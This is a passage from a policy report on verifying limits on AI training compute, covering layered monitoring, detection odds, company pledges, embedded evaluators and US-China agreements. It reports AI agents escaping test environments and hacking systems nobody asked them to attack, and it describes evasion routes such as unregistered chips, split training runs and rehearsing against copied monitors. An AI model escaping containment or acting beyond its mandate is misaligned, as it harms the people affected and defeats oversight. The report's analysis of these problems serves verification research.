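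Suppose each of the six layers has a 30% chance of catching a forbidden run within six months. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.7^6, or 12%, so the chance of detection is 88%. But some layers may fail together. Taps, power meters and built-in features can only observe chips that inspectors know about, so if a government runs its forbidden training on chips missing from the register, all three fail and the chance of detection falls to 66%. If the government also frightens its engineers into silence, whistleblowers and interviews fail too, leaving only intelligence work and a 30% chance of detection.

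A government could also build a copy of the monitoring equipment, practise on it in secret, and cheat only once it had found a method that worked. Ordinary tests would then overstate the chance of catching it. Cankaya replies that a government that wants to stay hidden has to evade every layer of monitoring every time, because a single detection would expose it. This is a good argument for making the layers as different as possible, with equipment from different suppliers and staff from different countries.

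False alarms accumulate across layers as well. If each layer has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest party in a six-month period, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. A deal that collapsed at the first alarm would last about two years on average. The members could instead agree to act only when two layers raise an alarm.

| Rule | Cheating detected | Honest party accused | Largest gain deterred |
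|---|---|---|---|
| Act on any alarm | 88% | 26% | 1.6 |
| Act when two layers agree | 58% | 3% | 3.8 |

The last column uses the cheating condition with false alarms, a discount factor of 0.9 and no penalty except renewed racing. Waiting for a second alarm misses many more violations, but it deters cheating even when the temptation is more than twice as large, because false alarms end the deal less often and honest parties have more to lose by cheating. This advantage disappears if one fault can trigger several layers at once.

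Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree beforehand to follow up a single alarm with increasingly intrusive checks, until they determine whether the cause was technical error or deliberate cheating. Without such a procedure, a side that cheated could blame every mismatch on a faulty machine.

### What counting compute can miss

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* calls verification through computing power one of the most promising approaches. How useful this approach is depends on whether dangerous models continue to need a lot of compute concentrated in a few places.

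Better algorithms make training sites harder to detect each year by reducing the compute a given model requires. Suppose that a dangerous model today takes a month to train on 100,000 chips, which use about 100 megawatts. If researchers halve the compute required each year, the same model will need about 12,500 chips after three years and about 6,000 after four. By then the site would be too small for satellites to find reliably, and faster chips would shrink it further. Each time members lowered the threshold to keep up, they would bring in more sites and more owners with no interest in frontier AI, so the cost of monitoring would rise even if nobody tried to cheat.

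A developer can also divide a training run among many sites. Ten sites of 1,000 chips each could do the work of one 10,000-chip cluster if they could exchange updates efficiently enough, and each would look like an ordinary commercial building. Without an agreement, companies have little reason to split runs because one large site is more efficient, but a ban on large runs would give anyone trying to evade it a reason to do so. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips first and data centres second, because a chip should be on the register wherever its owner puts it.

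Some of the work that makes a model dangerous may happen after the main training run. Developers improve finished models with further training, and a model can solve harder problems if it uses more compute to answer. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one bans further training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models. Inspectors would find a run that small much harder to notice. AI built into mobile devices such as weapons may need no data centre after training, and Harack and colleagues see severe political obstacles to inspecting such devices.

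Cankaya argues that totals are too coarse to check most of the rules governments might want, such as a ban on using approved models for cyberattacks. Inspectors would need a record of each piece of work, which is why the proposed taps record everything. The transparency-security trade-off applies here because a recording detailed enough to reveal a forbidden use also contains trade secrets and customers' conversations. Inspectors could check a limit on large training runs with much less information, so such a limit would be easier to accept, but it would be a safer basis for a three-year agreement than for a ten-year one.

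## The record of AI developers' promises

Network taps, power meters and sealed rooms would have to go into company-run data centres, so an agreement on compute would depend heavily on how those companies treat their promises. They have made public promises about safety since 2023, though few mention compute. Researchers have scored the older promises, and at least one company found its promise too burdensome to keep.

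### Pledges that researchers have scored

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, to guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, to label AI-generated content and to share information about risks, but they didn't promise to limit their compute.

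Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had made public. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero.

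These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but never described its precautions would have scored zero. It might have had a good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed description could help a thief. The study puts much of the blame on the design of the pledges. The White House created no way to monitor them, and their wording was often too vague to establish what would count as keeping them.

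At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025 saying which risks they considered intolerable. Four more joined later, and the signatories include Zhipu AI, a Chinese company. Each company also promised that, in the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the intolerable level. That promise could bind a developer before training begins, but each company sets its own limit and decides for itself whether a model has exceeded it.

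*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of the resulting frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were much stricter than anything the companies had agreed to, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke a promise.

### A promise that its author could rewrite

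Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most useful case, because it began with a firm promise and Anthropic has revised it several times. In the first version, from September 2023, the company said it would pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It also said it would test a model for dangerous abilities each time the model's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and every three months to check for improvements made after training.

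Some of the revisions loosened these promises. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six. In May 2025, days before it released a model that needed stricter security, it narrowed the list of insiders that its security had to withstand. The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the promise to stop unilaterally. Under the new version, it would consider a delay if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

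Anthropic published these changes, and the new policy added regular risk reports. Announcing that it will no longer stop unilaterally is also more honest than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it. Still, anyone who had relied on the 2023 promise would have lost its most important part, with no breach to complain about. James I similarly kept his lenders' money past the due date and demanded a renewal.

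The cheating condition helps explain why the promise didn't last. The main deterrent to cheating is c − d, the benefit a party loses when cooperation ends. A company that restrains itself alone has no cooperation to lose, so its promise depends entirely on the extra penalty S, which here is damage to its reputation. Meanwhile, g grows as rivals catch up. This is a reason to doubt any unilateral promise about compute, however sincere, but it applies less to promises that rivals make to each other.

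California has since given such policies some legal force. Its law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers that train models above 10^26 FLOP to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Developers may still rewrite the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

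In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement doesn't mention compute or commit the signatories to anything.

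The statement may still make later promises easier to keep. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He wanted companies to start designing mechanisms before the government got involved. An engineer considering reporting a forbidden training run now knows that over a thousand colleagues share the worry behind the rule.

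Rules for American companies might come before any international agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that such rules would also slow China down, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. The argument is strongest if China's progress depends mainly on copying. If Chinese companies could keep advancing on their own, American restraint would help them catch up, and the United States would soon want to abandon the rules.

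Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes the first new arrangement, a voluntary framework from August that lets the government review frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to it at the White House. The government did not plan to publish the framework, including its thresholds and the models it covers, so the public cannot tell whether it involves compute.

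The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework amounts to a licensing regime that Congress never authorised, with the president deciding when companies may release their models. If so, a company that broke its promise could be prevented from releasing its model on schedule, a heavier penalty than any of the other voluntary promises carries. But foreign governments can't rely on rules they haven't seen, and an arrangement that depends on one president's discretion may end when that president leaves office.

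### Amodei's first essay and its critics

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry in September to slow down. The essay gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of more AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company, access like an employee's.
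2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not limit compute. Evaluators could check compliance with a limit if the company later accepted one.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, rival chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Their support required little of them, because a company can endorse the idea of a common limit without accepting one, and can wait for the others to accept it first.

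Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but disagrees that the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A common slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage.

The essay partly answers Karpf's objection by calling on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The leader's offer to slow down is also worth more to the others than the same offer from a company that has fallen behind. The objection is strongest when companies choose the limit themselves, because a leader could pick one it has already passed. A regulator could prevent this by setting a limit that restricts the leader's next training run before its competitors' runs.

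### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or founders of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the accord has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
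2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

None of the layers limits compute or requires a company to report it. An auditor who checks the controls on a training run might learn its size, but the company could have trained a model ten times as large without breaking the accord.

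Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of its measures or had already promised to. The shallow-treaty argument therefore applies to it. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people. An overseer could at least embarrass a company that broke its promises, and nobody had that job under the 2023 pledges.

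The signatories and the White House disagreed about what the accord had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. The accord itself says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

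### Evaluators inside the companies

The most informative test of outside checking so far took place at Anthropic. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training compute, benchmarks, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

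METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Benchmark scores suggested a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

That range would make an agreement to limit the rate of progress hard to verify. If Anthropic had promised to progress no more than twice as fast as before, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had kept the promise, even with eleven weeks of access and a cooperative company. A limit on compute would be easier to check with the same access, because an evaluator with complete records could add up the chip-hours.

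METR's access revealed information that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

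Readers had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October, six METR employees had Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools.

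OpenAI announced a similar scheme in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A short delay could matter a great deal for a report on a forbidden training run that takes 30 days, though it hardly matters for one on a company's general practices.

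Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few people, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't make its supervisor leave, and the law would treat an accountant with METR's social ties as having a conflict of interest.

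Gyges wrote before METR published its report, which weakens the charge that METR would be too friendly to criticise its host. Gyges's point about authority still stands. But expelling METR would send a clear warning, as North Korea's expulsion of IAEA inspectors did. An evaluator that a company can dismiss therefore offers some protection against secret cheating, but none if the company no longer minds being found out.

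A further problem for an international agreement is that the parties may not trust the same evaluator. American readers may accept METR's account of the redacted material, but the Chinese government has little reason to. It would want its own evaluators, or at least ones it had helped choose, and Anthropic would be even less willing to show them its compute records.

### What Anthropic did in November

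*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a second essay published on 30 November, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. The law has five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and capability thresholds that a developer may not cross without matching progress in safety. According to Parekh, the testers could block both the release of a model and training inside the company.

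The essay considers limiting the compute that companies may use for AI research, but Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that lack adequate safeguards. He prefers this rule because it rewards companies for making their technology safer (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is necessary.

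This is a sensible incentive, but it makes monitoring harder. Inspectors can count chips without understanding the model that runs on them, whereas a capability threshold requires tests that everyone accepts and that the developer can't game. A national regulator could settle arguments about the tests within one country, but nobody could settle them between the United States and China. A limit on compute would therefore probably be the better starting point for those two countries, even if it is cruder.

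Anthropic also announced steps of its own. It postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable, though work on safety and security can continue. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better defences against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

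Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If a company produced a new frontier model every six months, 14 days would take up about 8% of the cycle, and 60 to 90 days a third to a half. The real slowdown would be smaller in both cases, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. The gap shows how a commitment problem affects a single company, since Anthropic wants everyone to accept a longer wait than it will accept alone.

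Checking the wait would also be difficult. An evaluator would need records showing who used the new model and for what, and would have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which often overlap. The delay in pretraining is simpler to check, and it is the only one of these steps that directly concerns a large use of compute. But a power meter outside the building might not detect it, because Anthropic could use the same chips to serve customers in the meantime.

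The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the day of the announcement, however, the company's shares rose 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading isn't enough to establish why. If investors reward caution, promises to slow down will be easier to keep than most modelers assume. But investors may equally have concluded that the delay would make no difference to profits, in which case the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if restraint would reduce its profits.

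Amodei's essay gives another explanation of why good conduct spreads, a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that to lead by example Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence, which speeds up everyone else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that Anthropic faces growing criticism from the AI safety community, which it once counted as its closest ally.

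Recruits can reward only practices they know about. A company might adopt embedded evaluators to attract staff and still run a secret training project, so pressure from recruits works best with monitoring.

| Promise | Does it cover compute? | Who can check? | What would a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | No | Anyone, from what companies publish | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Only if a company's own framework does | Mostly the company itself | Bad publicity |
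| Anthropic's scaling policy | As a trigger for tests | Anthropic, with some outside review | Bad publicity, and fines in California since 2026 |
| Federal model review, August 2026 | Unknown | The US government | Possibly a blocked release |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Auditors whom the company hires | Bad publicity |
| Embedded evaluators | They can see some compute data | The evaluators, subject to redactions | Whatever their report provokes |
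| Anthropic's waiting period and training delay | Indirectly | Anthropic, and evaluators if it shows them the records | Bad publicity |

### Limits based on a model's loss

OpenAI has suggested a different measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, and that no company cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

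Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers often express it as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A model with a loss of 2.08 has a perplexity of about 8, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. More compute and better algorithms both lower the loss, so a limit on loss, unlike a limit on compute, would not go out of date as algorithms improved.

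Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but says a pacing regime that based its limit on loss would have to make up for the measure's drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. Loss also depends on the text researchers use to measure it and on how a model divides words into pieces, so companies would need a common test.

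An inspector would have to run the model, or watch someone run it, to check its loss, whereas the total compute is visible from outside the model. Inspectors could use the two measures together, because a rise in compute without the expected fall in loss would suggest that the company was reporting the wrong loss or training something it had not declared.

Two competitors have shown each other data that companies rarely share. Neither has yet said what limit it would accept, but the exchange gives them a common scale for stating one, which the 2023 pledges lacked.

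### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Pachocki's plan calls for companies to adopt limits individually, and American antitrust law is a good reason for that wording. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to restrict output as illegal without considering its benefits. Victims can sue for three times their losses. A suit in September 2026 alleged that AI companies had agreed to slow down.

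Publicly supporting a rival's essay isn't the same as making an agreement with the rival. Plaintiffs generally need evidence of a shared understanding, because companies that face the same risks may act alike without one. A common limit, a start date and a way of checking would make companies' commitments to each other more credible, but would also make them look more like the kind of agreement that the law prohibits.

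A good purpose may not justify an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that the society could not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful, and that only Congress could make that exception.

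The best argument for an exemption is that rivals can't otherwise make the deal that would protect the public. An exemption would also let them use ordinary contracts. Courts won't enforce an illegal agreement, so today a company that cheated on a secret deal to slow down would owe its partners nothing. A lawful contract could set damages in advance, name an auditor and require each side to leave a deposit with a neutral bank. Companies would then have the hostages that Williamson described without having to wait for a regulator.

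Opponents can reply that the same contract would work well as a cartel. Companies that hold back better models face less pressure to cut prices, and the largest ones could choose limits that suit them and keep out newcomers. Once Congress granted an exemption, the companies that profited from it would also lobby to keep it.

Congress could reduce the danger by exempting only limits on the largest training runs from antitrust law, requiring a government agency to approve each agreement, and setting an expiry date. The Defense Production Act already gives similar protection to companies that make voluntary agreements under government supervision. A law that set the limit directly would avoid most of the problem, and companies may lobby for one together. Antitrust is therefore a much stronger objection to a private league of AI companies than to a public rule.

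### A state's promise and its hold on its firms

A government that signs an agreement on compute has to make its own companies obey. The European Union has some of the clearest powers to do so. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached or will reach 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can demand documents, test models and, since August 2026, impose fines.

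The Commission may soon have to show how far these powers reach. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

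If that exemption were read broadly, a company could describe a forbidden training run as research, which would seriously weaken any promise the EU made about compute. The AI Act also mainly concerns models that a company puts on the European market, so a developer that trained a model in Texas and kept it for its own use might have few obligations to the Commission. The EU could therefore promise to punish violations by companies that sell to Europeans, which is valuable, but not that nobody would train such a model.

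The American government is in a better position to make that second promise, because many of the leading developers and their largest clusters are on its territory. But it lacks a clear law. The August framework is voluntary and secret, the September accord has no penalties, and Amodei's proposals were still proposals in early December. A foreign government would reasonably ask Washington to pass a limit into law before relying on its signature.

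The Chinese government clearly has power over large companies. It stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares in 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, and fined its affiliate Alibaba about $2.8 billion the following year. Since 2023 it has regulated generative AI services offered to the public, and many providers must pass a security assessment. But these rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they leave much the same gap for internal training as the European law does.

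China's attempt to end Bitcoin mining is a closer test of whether it can control computing hardware. Miners run racks of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity, and in May 2021 the central government ordered a crackdown. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 46% in April to zero in July, then rose to 22% by September. The Centre thought it likely that many miners had never left and had hidden their location until they felt safe.

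The central government could therefore shut the large, visible sites within weeks, but a substantial industry survived in hiding. Training a frontier model would be harder to hide because it still works best at one large site, whereas mining machines barely need to communicate, so owners can scatter them among small sites.

The miners were also hiding from their own government. A laboratory with friends in the army or a provincial government might instead get their help in hiding, and officials in Beijing might prefer not to investigate. American inspectors who found an illegal cluster would then have to decide whether China had failed to enforce the limit or had chosen not to. Technical help could make a difference only in the first case.

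## Government agreements and proposed institutions for compute

As of early December 2026, no government had promised another to limit its compute or to let outsiders monitor it. The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about some accidents, but they had not agreed how to deal with an illegal cluster if American inspectors found one in China. The United States and its partners had agreed to protect the supply of chips.

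### What governments have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that a human, not AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon. This is the oldest relevant promise between the United States and China. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay on cooperation between the two countries, starts from this "modest accord". Neither side can check whether the other is keeping the promise, because software that advises on a launch looks like any other software from outside. If the promise holds, it is probably because no leader wants to lose control of nuclear weapons.

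In September 2026 the United States and China began to discuss AI more regularly. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, cautioned against expecting much from that month's summit in Washington. After the summit, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel through which each country would tell the other about AI incidents that might affect national security. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) had reported before the summit that nobody had yet explained which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would trigger a warning.

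Such a channel could still prevent a war. According to TechSpot, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because an intelligence report wrongly suggested that it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had made the mistake, and officials noticed it only when aircraft were already in the air.

A government has a good reason to use the channel when other countries might mistake an incident for an attack if it stayed silent, but not when reporting the incident would reveal that it had broken a rule. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. Governments then took only five months to negotiate a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents, so a duty to warn can be easy to agree on. But the channel would give nobody a reason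 to report a secret training run that goes to plan, because that is not an accident.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Without a text, the two sides could later disagree in good faith about what they had promised.

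A few days before those talks, the United States and several partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect AI supply chains. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, lists nine signatories: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) instead report ten. An American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to join the following week.

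The signatories committed to identifying technologies and infrastructure that China could interfere with, and to protecting technology that would give another state a military advantage if stolen. Radar Digital reports that they set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions. The declaration therefore covers access to chips but not how they are used.

| Agreement | What it binds governments to do | Does it touch compute? |
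|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons with humans | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Keep talking, and warn each other of incidents nobody has yet defined | No |
| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | Nothing specific in writing | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Identify and protect sensitive parts of the supply chain | It covers the supply of chips but not their use |

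The declaration could grow into a supplier club, but the list of nine leaves out Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML. The Dutch were expected to sign soon. A club without Taiwan could not credibly threaten to cut off a cheat's supply of the most advanced chips, unless the Taiwanese government followed the club's decisions without joining.

Several American think tanks want the dialogue with China to do more. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two governments use it to define their most urgent safety concerns and share research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that they write joint guidelines for the risks of rapidly improving AI and prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical skills needed for verification. Engineers from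 both countries could test a power sensor together long before either government was ready to accept a limit. The test would cost little and would begin to give both sides a shared estimate of the sensor's error rate.

### How much to agree on

Amodei's first essay proposes three steps, the third of which is coordination between governments. It also describes levels of international agreement, from bans on narrow uses of AI to a full pause in its development. Amodei adds that governments and companies need not take the three steps strictly in order.

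The promises that governments accept most easily aren't the easiest to monitor. The Lima accord started with a narrow ban and worked up, which seems natural because the easiest promise to accept comes first. But countries that banned the use of AI to design biological weapons would have to rule out a few forbidden questions among billions of permitted ones, on clusters of any size. A limit on large training runs would be a much bigger commitment for each government, but inspectors could check it by watching a fairly small number of sites.

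In the cheating condition, a narrow ban has a low chance of detection p, but the gain from cheating g may also be low, since few governments would gain much by letting software launch their missiles. A full pause has a higher p and a far higher g. A limit on the largest runs falls in between, and negotiators can adjust it. They can't adjust a full pause in the same way, so a government that regrets one has little choice but to leave.

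A pause on large training runs would also be easier to check than a slowdown in one respect, because any large run would be a breach and inspectors wouldn't have to determine its size or purpose. But chips that serve customers would keep working during a pause, so inspectors would still need to distinguish this work from training.

In his second essay, Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and warns against letting authoritarian states build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably have to be international. Lifland would pause AI research and development in the United States as soon as possible, partly to show China that the Americans were serious, and then try very hard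 to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

A unilateral pause would be a convincing signal because the United States would give up part of its lead, but it would lose more of that lead with every month of talks. If the American lead is eight months and China keeps going at full speed, a six-month pause would use up three quarters of it. China would then have a reason to prolong the negotiations, and American officials would have a reason to set a deadline. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) therefore insists on reciprocal restraint from China.

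Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact that does not depend on trust, built on shared warning signs and "enforceable brakes". The two countries would agree in advance on which warning signs require them to slow down, so they would not have to argue about it during a crisis. Enforcement is harder because neither country can apply brakes inside the other. Each could only slow its own companies or hinder the other's.

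### Threatening to throttle China

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib base their proposal in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) on the second possibility. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling and use the threat to obtain a deal that binds both sides. The most obvious way to throttle China would be to cut off the trade in advanced chips and the equipment that makes them.

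A country that is behind in AI may reject a pacing deal for fear of being locked into second place. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it would have had to give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. But whether a pacing deal makes second place permanent depends on what the deal limits. Suppose the largest American training runs use 10^27 FLOP and the largest Chinese ones use 10^26. If the deal lets each country at most double the size of its largest runs each year, and both do so, American runs will stay ten times as large for as long as the deal lasts. If the deal instead sets a fixed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, and Chinese runs triple in size each year, China will catch up in about two years.

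The ceiling should be much easier for China to accept and harder for the United States. Each country could hold out for the deal it prefers, as in Fearon's bargaining model. Goldstein and Salib's threat is a way to make holding out worse for China.

China may also expect to overtake the United States without a deal. InternetUA cites analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence who think the two countries are moving towards parity and China could lead the world in large language models by 2030. A government that believed this would see little reason to sign a deal now unless throttling would change the forecast.

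Recent American policy gives China reasons to doubt the threat. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The president had first asked for 20%. By December the administration had approved sales of the H200, a more capable chip. Because the government has sold exemptions from its own controls, it may seem willing to sell more.

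The threat also invites retaliation. China dominates rare earth refining, which manufacturers depend on for magnets and electronics, and its 2025 export restrictions helped bring about a trade truce. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption was reshaping American strategy. It adds that China doesn't want the chips on offer. If so, a threat to withhold them would put less pressure on China, although China would find it harder to do without chipmaking machines.

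The United States imposed broad controls on chip exports in October 2022 and persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own exports the following year. Presidents have traded small concessions while keeping the power to reverse them. This record suggests that China would expect some throttling, perhaps for a while, and American companies to lobby against it from the start.

A threat works only if the target can escape it by complying. If Beijing thinks that Washington will restrict it regardless, it gains nothing by signing an agreement. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), because steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise to withdraw it less believable.

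A rough example shows how the two beliefs interact. Suppose that China values its options as follows:

- Racing without throttling: 45
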